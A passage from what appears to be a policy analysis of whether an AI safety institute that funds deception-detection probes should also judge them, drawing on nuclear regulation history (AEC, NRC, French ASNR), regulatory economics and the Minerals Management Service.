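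People learn new things by linking them to what they already know, so students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much better than beginners did. Brief exposure is not enough, because the skill builds up over many practice problems. Someone who has trained a probe and watched it fail outside its training domain will ask which tasks a developer's probe was trained on, a question that may not occur to someone who has only read about probes.

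Cohen and Levinthal thought that an organisation can hire or contract for this knowledge when it needs it only up to a point, because much of the useful knowledge concerns the organisation's own problems and routines, which new technical staff take a long time to learn. They also described *lockout*, in which an organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to notice developments that show it needs to start again, while the cost of catching up rises. A regulator that plans to buy in expertise once AI systems become dangerous may therefore be unable to tell when that has happened.

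A body that judges safety has more need of its own research when outsiders' findings are complex and not aimed at its needs. That research adds nothing if anyone can understand the findings without training. Detecting deception is clearly a difficult field where the body needs its own research, while confirming that nobody has altered a model's files is close to simple enough for it to do without.

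The evidence for this theory is indirect. Cohen and Levinthal tested whether firms' research spending responds to how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn, and their regressions supported the idea. That suggests companies behave as if research were worth paying for as a way to learn. The study didn't compare the verdicts of assessors who do and don't do research, and none of the organisations was a regulator. The theory also implies a risk for the institute. People who share one specialised body of expertise can become closed to outside ideas, which is known as the "not-invented-here" syndrome, and an organisation that does fairly well with an inferior method may never gain enough experience of a better one to see its advantage. An institute that researches only probes could become expert in them but undervalue other methods.

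*Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012), a doctoral thesis on regulators with several jobs, describes a similar dispute at a congressional hearing in March 2010 over whether the Federal Reserve should go on supervising banks while setting monetary policy. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that its expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Supporters added that contact with banks gave it better data for monetary policy. Opponents feared a form of self-review, in which the Fed might use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as their supervisor. Congress let the Fed keep supervising banks but moved consumer protection to a new bureau with its own head that was formally still part of the Fed.

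### Staff, speed and access

An AI institute also has practical reasons to do research, including recruitment. Few people can judge a test for deception in an AI model, and companies compete to hire them. Fewer will probably take a job running other people's tests than one that lets them experiment and publish, though this is only a reasonable guess about what researchers want. The drawback is that good researchers arrive with favourite methods and may be biased towards them when judging safety.

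Speed matters because developers release new models every few months. If a new model reasons in a way the existing test cannot assess, a body without researchers has to find a contractor, agree terms and wait. The contractor may also work for developers. An in-house team can start at once if its members have kept up with the field.

A probe reads numbers from inside a model, so an institute that uses one needs much more access than an ordinary user has. An institute with no legal right to that access, such as the UK AI Security Institute, depends on companies' consent. Companies have more reason to consent if the institute's researchers might find a flaw that the companies' own staff missed. This dependence also gives the institute a reason not to annoy the companies. A legal right of access would avoid that problem, but the institute would still need staff who could use the access.

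The most serious danger is reliance on developers' data. Suppose a developer has five independent tests for deception, each missing a deceptive model 20% of the time. The chance that at least one test clears a deceptive model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that reports only the most favourable result can therefore submit a genuine test result that is only weak evidence that the model is not deceptive. Requiring developers to report every test would help, but an assessor needs some experience to notice that an obvious test is missing, and the means to run it independently.

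### Adding knowledge to the model

The weak trials in the model of early adoption passed 70% of working techniques and 30% of worthless ones. Suppose that in-house research produces a better trial, which passes 90% of working techniques and 10% of worthless ones. The other numbers stay the same, including the sponsor's loss of 1 if it abandons the project. After one pass, the probability that the technique works is

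0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

That is above the sponsor's threshold of 0.6, so it adopts, and the expected value to the public is

0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = +0.25.

The neutral body with weak trials achieved only +0.065, so a mildly biased expert can serve the public almost four times as well as a neutral body that knows less.

| Expected value to the public | Weak trials | Better trial |
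|---|---|---|
| Neutral body | +0.065 | +0.25 |
| Sponsor that loses 1 by abandoning | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Sponsor that loses more than 3.5 by abandoning | −1.5 | −1.5 |

But a neutral body with the better trial also gets +0.25, because 0.90 is above its threshold of 0.8. The whole gain therefore comes from the knowledge rather than from combining the roles. By this calculation, a combined body is better only if a separate one could not get the same knowledge.

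Better evidence makes a stake less harmful. With weak trials, a stake above 0.5 was enough to make the sponsor adopt too soon. A technique that fails the better trial has only a 10% chance of working, so adopting it is worth 5 × 0.1 − 4 = −3.5, and the sponsor will reject it unless it would lose more than that by abandoning the project. With a stake above 3.5, the sponsor adopts the technique whatever the trial's result, so the expected value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5. Better trials also help only if the sponsor runs them, and in the original model a stake above 1.5 was enough for it to skip testing.

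This assumes that staff read the result honestly, and the experiments by Schultze and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they will. Suppose the sponsor's staff explain away a fraction *f* of failures and count them as passes. Working techniques then pass with probability 0.9 + 0.1*f* and worthless ones with probability 0.1 + 0.9*f*, and the expected value falls to 0.25 − 1.75*f*. If staff explain away more than about 11% of failures, the large advantage of expertise in this model disappears, and the public would have been better off with the neutral body and its weak trials. If they explain away one failure in seven, the expected value is zero.

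### Joining and splitting tasks in economic theory

Economists have asked more generally when one organisation should do several jobs. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered how to get people to look for evidence when their reward can depend on the final decision but not on how hard they searched. Suppose one investigator has to look for reasons both to tighten and to loosen the limit in the deception test, and the limit stays the same if the two sides balance. If the investigator is rewarded for a change, then after finding a good argument on one side they no longer want to find one on the other. If they are rewarded for leaving the limit alone, it is easiest not to look at all. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side wins, both have a reason to search.

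Advocates may also conceal inconvenient evidence, which is tolerable only if an opponent can find it. On this view, the institute's attachment to its probe would be useful in someone arguing for the probe but harmful in the person deciding. The theory therefore supports letting a sponsor make its case to a separate judge, but only if there is also a motivated opponent. Developers will challenge the probe's false alarms but not the cases it misses, so somebody would have to pay for a search for missed cases.

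Economists also argue for splitting tasks to limit corruption. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who may make private deals with the firm they oversee. Dividing the tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators can leave each with less discretion to use in such a deal. The result holds when regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its hidden characteristics. The model is about capture, so it doesn't cover an institute that overrates its own probe without having made a deal with anyone. Splitting the tasks might still help in that case by reducing discretion, but the model doesn't establish that it would.

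How two bodies combine their decisions also matters. Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* draws on work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz to distinguish the error of accepting something bad from the error of rejecting something good. In the adoption model, suppose two mildly biased bodies each run one weak trial. If both must approve a technique, they adopt 49% of working techniques and 9% of worthless ones, the same rates as the neutral body. If either can approve it alone, they adopt 91% and 51%, and the expected value drops to −0.565. A second agency therefore helps in this case only if it has a veto.

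### Regulators with several missions

Research on real agencies mostly concerns conflicting duties, which is a different problem from having a stake in a technique. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews this work and describes *priority goal ambiguity*, the leeway staff have in deciding which of several goals comes first. This ambiguity makes employees less sure what their work is for, and agencies tend to drift towards whatever is easiest to measure. An AI institute could easily count the developers using its probe, but would find it harder to count the deceptive models the probe had missed.

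Researchers and practitioners generally recommend splitting such agencies. Carrigan and Poole are more cautious, because a combined agency can share information and avoid duplicated work and turf wars. The usual compromise is to keep one agency but give each mission its own offices, professions or computer systems. Carrigan and Poole point out that this reduces confusion but may also destroy the exchange of information that justified combining the missions. If the institute forbids its assessors to talk to its researchers, the assessors will learn little from the research.

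Carrigan's thesis compared multi-purpose regulators with other US federal agencies, using the scores that the White House budget office gave 144 agencies' programmes between 2002 and 2008 for achieving their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with another function averaged 47.9 out of 100, while the rest averaged 56.9. After adjusting for funding and political leaning, the gap was 9.5 points, and it was the same size when agencies were compared only with others in the same government department.

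This seems to support separation, but another test is more relevant to a research funder. Agencies that combined research and development with other functions scored 0.7 points higher, with a standard error of 4.4, so Carrigan found no significant effect. This is weak evidence that combining them does no harm, because the margin of error includes a loss of about 8 points and most of the agencies tested are not regulators.

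The scores also don't show that agencies sacrifice regulation to their other work. Within the 38 agencies, regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and other programmes 48.2. Staff did seem less certain of their purpose, with 29.1% strongly agreeing that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. Taking this into account reduced the performance gap by only 14%, so confusion about goals explains at most a small part of it.

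There are several other reasons for caution. The Bush administration's budget office gave higher scores to agencies with more conservative leanings, and the analysis can adjust for this only roughly. Only 11 of the agencies did nothing but regulate. Carrigan also raises the possibility that legislators combine functions where the work is tangled and difficult, in which case low scores would reflect the work and not the combination. Most importantly for the institute, the scores measure whether an agency met its goals, so an institute that got every developer to adopt a bad test might have scored very well.

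### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan's main case is the US Minerals Management Service, which became a standard example of what goes wrong when an agency's roles conflict. It leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling and collected the government's share of the proceeds. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil. Critics said the agency had been bound to neglect safety because it raised money from drilling, and within a month of the explosion the interior secretary had announced its break-up.

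Carrigan thinks this explanation gives too much weight to tax collection. The tax collectors worked mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff around the Gulf, under different associate directors, and only a few senior officials dealt with both. The two divisions competed for money, and from the early 1980s to 1997, the offshore division's budget fell by 38% in real terms while the revenue division's grew. Critics also emphasized a rule that let the agency keep some of the fees it collected. But those fees came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so the agency did not earn more by letting companies start production.

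Political pressure seems a better explanation. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, counted the congressional hearings where the agency's staff testified. Offshore regulation was a substantial topic at 22 of them between 1982 and 1995, but only one between 1996 and 2009, when presidents of both parties and much of the public wanted more drilling.

The agency's history also shows that separation can cause problems. Before 1982, two other agencies shared the offshore work, and a congressional committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". The government created the Minerals Management Service partly to end this. But the new agency kept its own divisions so far apart that the offshore staff did not pass on production data the tax auditors needed. For most of the agency's life, its best-documented failure was in collecting money, and this lack of contact was the cause.

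This defence removes much of the blame from revenue collection, but much less from the promotion of drilling. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan argued that the agency's notorious misconduct, including gifts from companies and sexual relationships with their employees, occurred largely in the revenue unit. But government investigators also found that staff in Lake Charles, Louisiana, one of five district offices overseeing drilling in the Gulf, had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from the companies they regulated. Carrigan also accepts that having leasing and safety in a single division made it easier for the agency to favour development when politicians pressed for it.

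By October 2011 three new agencies had taken over revenue, leasing and safety. Carrigan concludes that the formal split did little to change how their staff worked together. The reform is hard to judge by its results, because the government tightened drilling rules and sought more money for oversight at the same time, and because disasters of this size are too rare for a few years without one to prove much. In 2013 the Interior Department created the Ocean Energy Safety Institute, based at Texas A&M University, to advise regulators and train their staff in the latest offshore technology. So the safety regulator still needed a source of technical knowledge after the split, and the government placed that source in a body with no regulatory power.

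### Doing, checking and inventing

In the case for combined roles, "research" can mean three things. A body's own staff can run experiments. The body can pay for confirmatory research, which checks the safety claims of others and doesn't develop the technique. Or it can fund the invention of new techniques, usually by giving grants to outsiders. The imaginary institute did the last when it paid a university to build a probe, and its own assessors might never have trained one.

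Absorptive capacity is a reason for the body to do research itself rather than only fund it. The people who run the experiments learn the most, so a grant to a university mainly improves the university's ability to judge deception tests. Grant officers learn something from reading proposals, and Cohen and Levinthal count knowing who understands what as part of absorptive capacity, but this is a poor substitute for seeing a probe fail in one's own experiments.

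Confirmatory research has almost as strong a claim, because it can supply the better trial in the model. The research office of the US nuclear regulator exists largely to do this kind of work. It also creates a weaker conflict of interest, because a team checking a probe can do its job equally well by finding that the probe works or that it doesn't. Once the team has published a verdict, it has something to defend, so some self-review remains. The assessor benefits most if its own staff do the checking, since a contractor's report may be as hard for them to evaluate as a developer's.

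The argument is much weaker for funding inventions. Governments have a good separate reason to fund them, because companies may underinvest in tests that could delay their own products. But the public body that pays need not be the one that judges the results. A science ministry could fund the probe while the assessor kept a laboratory to examine it.

Checking techniques is hard to separate from inventing them in practice. Researchers may have to build a better probe to find out why an existing one fails, and they then have a stake in the technique they invented. If the institute forbade them to build anything, they would learn less and the work would be less attractive to good researchers. The institute could instead let its staff build probes to learn how probes fail, and let another body decide whether any of those probes belongs in a standard.

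## Nuclear safety research: the American split and the French merger

In 1974, the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed nuclear reactors, funded research on their safety and licensed companies to run them. Congress gave development to one successor and licensing to another. It also gave the licensing body control of research that its staff previously had to request. France kept its nuclear regulator and its main safety research institute separate for more than twenty years, then merged them in 2025.

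### One agency with two purposes

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, chiefly to make nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also required it to encourage a commercial nuclear power industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these two duties were incompatible within a single agency. They wrote as historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's licensing work, so this is the regulator's own account of its predecessor.

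The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was charged with promoting nuclear power. It also funded safety research, mostly by paying contractors to run government laboratories such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It wrote the requirements for nuclear plants, and its regulatory staff reviewed each plant against them. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gave separate advice on every application, but the AEC's five commissioners were responsible for both promotion and safety.

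In 1956 a group of utilities wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, at the Fermi plant in Michigan. The AEC issued the construction permit even though the ACRS had grave reservations about building breeders without more experimental evidence. Three labour unions sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the AEC in 1961. In October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, as Walker recounts in *Containing the Atom* (1992). Two pieces of metal that the builders had installed to limit the damage if fuel ever melted had broken loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

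The accident did not seriously threaten the public, and it doesn't prove that the AEC was wrong to grant the permit, since the ACRS had not predicted this particular fault. Walker also found that the AEC's development side did not interfere directly in licensing. The pressure was more indirect, because regulatory staff knew that expensive requirements and long reviews could make nuclear power less competitive with coal. They largely ignored the ACRS's advice to look for designs that could withstand a melted core, but Walker gives more weight to an honest disagreement about engineering than to this pressure. The staff wanted to protect people by keeping reactors away from cities, while the ACRS put more faith in better safety equipment.

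### A nine-inch core

The dispute over emergency cooling did the most damage to the AEC. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system quickly supplies more water. Until the mid-1960s the AEC counted on the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity if the fuel melted. As reactors grew larger, experts realised that molten fuel might get through the containment. Public safety then depended on an emergency system that nobody had fully tested under the conditions of a major accident.

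In 1966 the AEC asked a task force to study the problem. Its chairman, William Ergen, came from Oak Ridge, and the other members came from industry or from laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. Ergen warned the ACRS that this membership might make the report too optimistic. The report, published in October 1967, expressed confidence in existing emergency systems but admitted that the containment might fail if they did not work. The AEC's press release did not mention either finding.

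The AEC planned to settle the question mainly with the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), in which researchers in Idaho would let the coolant escape from a working 50-megawatt reactor. To prepare for it, they ran smaller tests without nuclear fuel. In November and December 1970 they did four of these with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant. They let the cooling water out and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

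This did not mean that a real plant's cooling would fail. The model had one coolant loop, while a power plant has two to four, so the water might reach the core by another route. The researchers were worried because nobody had expected the result. Designers and regulators used calculations to predict how emergency cooling would behave, and those calculations had missed something important. One scientist felt fairly sure that water would reach a real core, but could not say how large the margin of safety was.

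In early 1971, Oak Ridge scientists reported a separate problem with the thin metal tubes that hold a reactor's fuel. In an accident, the tubes can swell until they block the cooling water, or turn brittle and shatter. Industry experiments had suggested that the swelling would not exceed 60%, but the Oak Ridge team found that it could exceed 100%. Manufacturers said the tubes would hold as long as they stayed below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). The Oak Ridge team found serious brittleness after two minutes at 2,500°F, and after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F. A temperature limit was therefore not enough on its own, because the time the tubes spent at high temperature also mattered.

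### A standard written before the evidence

The AEC's director of regulation, Harold Price, gave the cooling question to a task force of senior staff under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer who had chaired the ACRS. Meanwhile, the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet. According to Walker, it did not even tell its congressional oversight committee until two members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

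On 19 June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued an interim standard. It limited tube temperature to 2,300°F, required plants to cool the tubes before they turned brittle, and allowed no more than 1% of the metal to react with steam or water. To account for the Idaho result, it also required manufacturers to assume that any emergency water injected while the coolant was still escaping would miss the core.

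The rules were strict enough that some plants had to run at lower power to meet them, by an estimated 7% or 8% at two reactors in Florida. But Walker concludes that their timing was mainly political. More than fifty applications were waiting, congressional hearings on licensing were due to open three days later, and President Nixon had just called the breeder reactor the country's best hope for clean and economical energy. Walker argues that the AEC could have waited for more tests if its priority had been the technical question.

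The Atomic Energy Commission's own experts were not convinced by the standard. Members of Hanauer's group disagreed about whether the computer programs behind it were reliable. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, reported that his staff doubted that the 2,300°F limit would always keep the fuel tubes from turning brittle. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II plant in New York said it did not have enough information to grant one.

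The AEC then held public hearings on the standard, starting in early 1972. They took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. Walker and Wellock describe the changes in the final rule as small but important. The hearings also made public the disagreements among the AEC's experts, which no internal review had done.

The later evidence favoured the AEC's engineering judgement. LOFT ran its first test of a large pipe break with nuclear fuel in December 1978. According to *Seventies*, an undated online history of reactor safety in that decade, these experiments showed how conservative the official calculation method was, meaning it made an accident look worse than it would probably be. Walker also concludes that the technical problems proved solvable.

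This complicates the argument that a promotional mandate leads to unsafe standards. The AEC had good reason to want emergency cooling to work, and it seems to have been roughly right that it would. But it could not prove this in 1971, and LOFT was originally scheduled to test a nuclear core between May and December of that year. The clearest harm from the AEC's arrangements was a seven-year delay in getting the answer, during which regulators had to license plants without it.

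### Who controlled the research budget

The AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, under Milton Shaw, managed LOFT and most other safety research. The division's main job was to develop reactors, and the breeder was its highest priority. The regulatory staff, who needed the test results to judge licence applications, could ask for experiments but did not control the money.

The minutes of the ACRS's *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971), held the day after the *Post* story appeared, show how this worked. Hanauer said that when he had recently needed to redirect $100,000 of safety research money, the division had not been fully responsive, though it found the money once it was clear that he absolutely needed it. Andrew Pressesky, who managed nuclear safety research for the division, said that the division did not feel obliged to maintain a "sufficient" programme.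 The AEC was spending about $23 million a year on safety research for light-water reactors, the kind utilities were building, while less than $1 million a year went on direct support for the regulatory staff. A committee meant to coordinate the two sides had not met for a year.

Pressesky replied that nobody had singled out emergency cooling as needing research until the recent tests exposed the problem. That is fair about the steam blockage, which surprised everyone, but less fair as a general defence, because the ACRS had been calling since 1966 for more research on emergency cooling and melted cores.

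By then the funding shortage was affecting the investigation itself. Hanauer learned that eight of the twelve people working on LOFT support in Idaho would lose their jobs within months without more money. He also learned that the researchers had taken apart the nine-inch apparatus to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, appealed to the White House budget office, which offered another $2 million. A senior AEC official thought the programme needed an extra $30 million or $40 million.

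The AEC also had a reason unrelated to the breeder to play down its need for research. In the late 1960s, budget officials had asked why spending on safety research should grow when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. Hanauer described a similar difficulty at the 1971 meeting, saying he did not know how to tell companies that research was necessary if they could get a licence without it. When a regulator asks for more evidence about a safety system, it raises the question of why it has already approved plants that use that system. This is a form of self-review, and it would have been a problem even for a regulator with no interest in promoting nuclear power.

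Industry was unlikely to fill the gap. Manufacturers spent heavily on designing their own safety systems, but many thought the AEC's research concentrated on accidents that would almost never happen. In early 1971 the manufacturers offered to help pay for a joint programme if the utilities did the same. David Okrent of the ACRS asked whether this would move the research even further from what regulators needed. Pressesky replied that industry would support the programme only if it met the regulators' needs, because companies wanted their licences. His argument is plausible for questions that are holding up a licence, but not for questions the regulator hasn't thought of yet.

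### Two allegations

*Seventies* reports that articles in *Science* accused Shaw's division of diverting money from light-water safety research to speed up work on the breeder reactor, and of forbidding safety researchers to have direct contact with the regulatory staff.

The regulator's histories support much of the first accusation. Walker and Wellock say that the AEC diverted money from LOFT and other light-water safety projects to breeder development. In his longer book, Walker says more precisely that when the budget tightened, Shaw reduced light-water safety research and increased research on the *safety* of breeders. Spending on light-water safety fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970. The fall was similar in size to the breeder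 safety budget. That fits the accusation but doesn't prove that the money moved from one to the other, because breeder safety had some funding before the cuts began.

Shaw moved this money with the commissioners' knowledge and support, and both they and their overseers in Congress wanted the breeder quickly. LOFT's budget rose, although rising construction costs absorbed much of the increase. Walker doubts that tight budgets were the main reason for LOFT's delays. The contractor managed the project badly, the AEC changed the purpose of the experiment in 1967, and Shaw insisted on strict quality standards for the test reactor. Other tests did stop for lack of money. The breeder therefore drew resources away from safety research on reactors that people already lived near, but it was only one reason, and perhaps not the largest, that the regulators lacked LOFT's results in 1971.

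The second allegation has weaker support. Walker describes poor communication between the two sides and records complaints from regulatory staff that the division did not always tell them what projects would cost or when they would finish. But he also mentions informal contacts. The minutes of the ACRS meeting list both regulatory staff and researchers from the Idaho contractor as attending. At that meeting Morris Rosen, one of the regulators, reported that some of the contractor's best people thought the existing computer programs were inadequate for large reactors. A complete ban does not fit what happened in the spring of 1971, though the division may have issued an order that people ignored or that it had dropped by then.

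Even without a ban on talking to the scientists, the regulators could still be unable to order an experiment.

### What Congress separated

The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill to break up the AEC, described the agency's regulatory side as "weak and undernourished". Regulation received 14% of the AEC's combined spending on regulation and civilian reactor development in fiscal 1974 ($54 million of $386 million), up from 3.8% in 1969.

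These shares are weak evidence of neglect, because building an experimental reactor costs far more than reviewing someone else's plans. The committee's figures for equipment are better evidence. The AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion in total, while the regulators had one laboratory, in New Jersey, worth $1.7 million. The regulators therefore had almost no equipment of their own for testing a developer's claims.

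The original bill, introduced at the Nixon administration's request, would have split the AEC into a development agency and a licensing commission but left safety research with the development agency. The commission could have used the agency's staff or hired outside contractors, and the agency would have helped set research priorities. The committee considered this largely the same as the existing system, so it created a research office inside the commission, with its own director, equal in rank to the directors responsible for reactor safety and for the security of nuclear materials. It expected most of the 54 people who managed the AEC's reactor safety research to move there.

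The committee thought that this was needed "to complete the separation of nuclear regulation from development", so it treated control over research as part of independence. Without its own research, a regulator would have depended on the promoter for evidence, however independent its commissioners were. The committee expected the regulator to have an operating budget of $125.4 million for fiscal 1975, including about $53 million for research.

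It gave a related reason for extending the regulator's licensing powers to more of the development agency's own demonstration reactors. Early involvement would give the regulator more expertise in new designs before companies applied to build them. Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity gives a similar reason for an organisation to do research.

The committee left some safety research with the development agency, which kept the people it needed for safety work on new reactors, including the breeder. A developer cannot sensibly design a reactor without studying how it might fail, so Congress could not have cleanly separated development from safety research. It could, however, make sure that the developer was not the only one doing safety research.

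President Ford signed the final act on 11 October 1974, and both successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The regulator became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The development agency became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977.

The AEC is a poor example of an agency favouring a safety technique because it funded the technique's development. Reactor manufacturers had designed most of the emergency cooling systems, and the AEC's own researchers produced the evidence against those systems. The AEC failed by spending too little on research that might cast doubt on reactors it had already licensed, and by being slow to use the results. If the imaginary AI institute had a duty to promote AI companies, the AEC's history would be a reason to look for deception tests that the institute had never funded. The danger that the institute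 might favour its own probe is a different one, and the 1974 reform did not address it.

### Research in borrowed laboratories

The final text, which a committee reconciled from the House and Senate versions in its report, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974), put some limits on the NRC's research. The act transferred to the NRC the staff it needed for research "for the purpose of confirmatory assessment" relating to licensing and regulation. This is the origin of the idea that the American nuclear regulator does only confirmatory research and leaves reactor development to industry and the Department of Energy.

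The limit is looser than it sounds. The phrase appears in a clause about which staff to transfer, while the section that sets up the research office lets it do or commission any research the NRC considers necessary for its licensing and regulatory work. An investigation into why emergency water fails to reach a core would qualify. Designing a better way to deliver the water might also qualify, if the NRC thought it needed such a design to judge the existing systems.

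Congress later added to the 1974 law a requirement that the NRC draw up a long-term plan for developing new or improved safety systems for nuclear plants (*42 USC 5845*). The NRC does not have to build anything under this requirement, and another body could carry out the projects. But a regulator that helps develop a safety system and then judges a plant that uses it is in much the same position as the institute with its probe. So the law has never strictly limited the NRC to checking, even though checking was the reason for giving it researchers.

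The NRC also had to use laboratories it did not own. Most of the 54 people the Senate committee wanted to transfer managed research rather than running experiments. Contractors did the work, mostly in facilities that the AEC owned, and those facilities went to the development agency. The act requires other federal agencies to help set priorities for the research the NRC requests, to carry it out for payment, and to give the NRC information and access to their facilities. The main owner of these laboratories since 1977 has been the Department of Energy, which supports the development of nuclear power.

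This arrangement lets the NRC choose the research questions but gives it less control over the people who answer them. That is still a large improvement on 1971, when Hanauer had to ask a development division for $100,000. The NRC can now choose an experiment that a promoter would rather avoid, pay for it and read the results first. But a laboratory may be helping to develop a reactor for the Department of Energy while it tests the safety of a similar one for the NRC, so its scientists may be reviewing their colleagues' work or their own.

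In 1978 Congress added section 170A, a rule on contractors' conflicts of interest, to the Atomic Energy Act. Anyone seeking a contract to do research or give technical advice for the NRC must disclose other work or relationships that might make the advice less impartial. The NRC can refuse the contract or attach conditions that remove the conflict. If no conditions would remove it, the NRC can still award the contract if it decides that doing so is in the country's best interests, but it must limit the conflict as far as it can.

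That exception is necessary in a field where only a few laboratories have the equipment and people to do certain experiments. A rule that barred everyone with a connection to reactor development could leave the NRC with nobody competent to hire. The same would probably be true of deception tests. But the exception leaves the NRC to decide whether its own need for expertise outweighs the conflict. The rule also covers only the contractor's interests, not the NRC's attachment to research it has commissioned.

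### France merges its experts and its regulator

France's nuclear safety researchers once worked within the CEA, the state body that develops nuclear technology, much as American researchers worked for the AEC. In 2002 the government moved them to a separate public institute, the IRSN, which did research on nuclear safety and radiation and gave technical opinions on individual plants. The nuclear safety authority, which became fully independent in 2006 as the ASN, made the decisions. Like the United States, France had separated safety research from the promotion of nuclear power, but it had also kept that research separate from regulation.

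In February 2023 the government announced that it would merge the IRSN into the ASN. It was planning at least six new reactors, and it argued that a single body would bring scarce skills together and work faster than two. The IRSN's unions went on strike, arguing that experts would find it harder to give unwelcome advice if they worked for the people making the decision, and that a reorganisation would distract both bodies just as their workload was growing. The National Assembly voted the plan down in March.

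Parliament's office for evaluating science and technology supported a single independent authority that July, and the government brought the merger back as a bill. The bill became law in May 2024, and the combined Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR) began work on 1 January 2025.

The case for the French merger had to differ from the American committee's case for a research office. In 1974 the American regulators had no independent source of research, so a research office gave them knowledge they lacked. The ASN already had the IRSN, so the merger could improve decisions only if closer contact made the same knowledge more useful or quicker to obtain. That is possible, since colleagues can settle a misunderstanding in conversation that might otherwise take an exchange of formal letters. This benefit is smaller than the one Congress sought, and the French government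 had to weigh it against the loss of a second organisation that spoke publicly on nuclear safety.

The unions' strongest point concerned advice on particular plants. The IRSN published its opinions, so anyone could compare what the experts had advised with what the ASN decided. When the two differed, the ASN had to be ready to explain why. Within one organisation, an expert and a decision-maker can settle their disagreement before outsiders know about it. A draft may become a little milder after a meeting with the people who have to act on it, without anybody suppressing a report.

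The merger also created some new self-review. The IRSN had developed ASTEC, software for simulating severe reactor accidents. If an operator's calculations now disagree with ASTEC's, the ASNR has to choose between them, even though it owns ASTEC. This conflict is milder than the imaginary institute's, because the ASNR does not make operators use its software and because a disagreement can reveal a mistake in either program. It would become more serious if the ASNR started to treat agreement with ASTEC as the test of a good calculation.

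Parliament responded to such worries by requiring the ASNR's rules of procedure to distinguish the staff who carry out an expert assessment from those who prepare the decision. The law also provides for publication of the experts' conclusions. The ASNR sets much of the detail itself. The timing of publication is especially important. If an opinion appears before the decision rather than alongside it, outsiders can challenge the regulator while it can still change its mind, instead of mostly criticising the decision afterwards.

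The ASNR has no legal duty to promote nuclear power, so in that respect France has kept the separation that Congress made in 1974. But the full title of the 2024 law presents the reform as a response to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry, and the government's main argument for it was speed. The AEC's interim cooling standard shows the risk of that kind of pressure. The AEC had competent researchers and a task force at work, but it issued the standard before they had finished.

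## Health, environmental and workplace regulators that fund research

Outside nuclear power, American agencies have separated research from rule-making and enforcement in several ways. The five cases here range from one agency that did nearly everything to a research institute with no say over most of the rules. Most of the research was medical or environmental, so no case exactly matches the imaginary institute and its probe.

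| Case | Who paid for the research | Who wrote the rules | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of research subjects, until 2000 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | The federal health department | An office inside NIH |
| Workplace safety since 1970 | NIOSH, in the health department | OSHA, in the Labor Department | OSHA's inspectors, with appeals to a separate commission |
| Environmental advisers, 2017–2020 | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | EPA | Advisory committees judged the science behind the rules |
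| Air pollution reanalysis, 1997–2000 | EPA and vehicle makers, through a joint institute | EPA | The institute's reviewers judged the research |
| EPA's research office, until 2025 | EPA | Other EPA offices | EPA and the states |

### Research subjects and the National Institutes of Health

NIH is the US government's main funder of medical research. Since 1974, federal regulations have required universities and hospitals that take such funding to have a committee review studies on people, and generally to get the participants' informed consent. Until 2000, an office within NIH, the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), enforced these rules. For much of that time its director reported to the official responsible for NIH's outside grants, so when the office found fault with a study, it might be criticising a decision its director's boss had approved.

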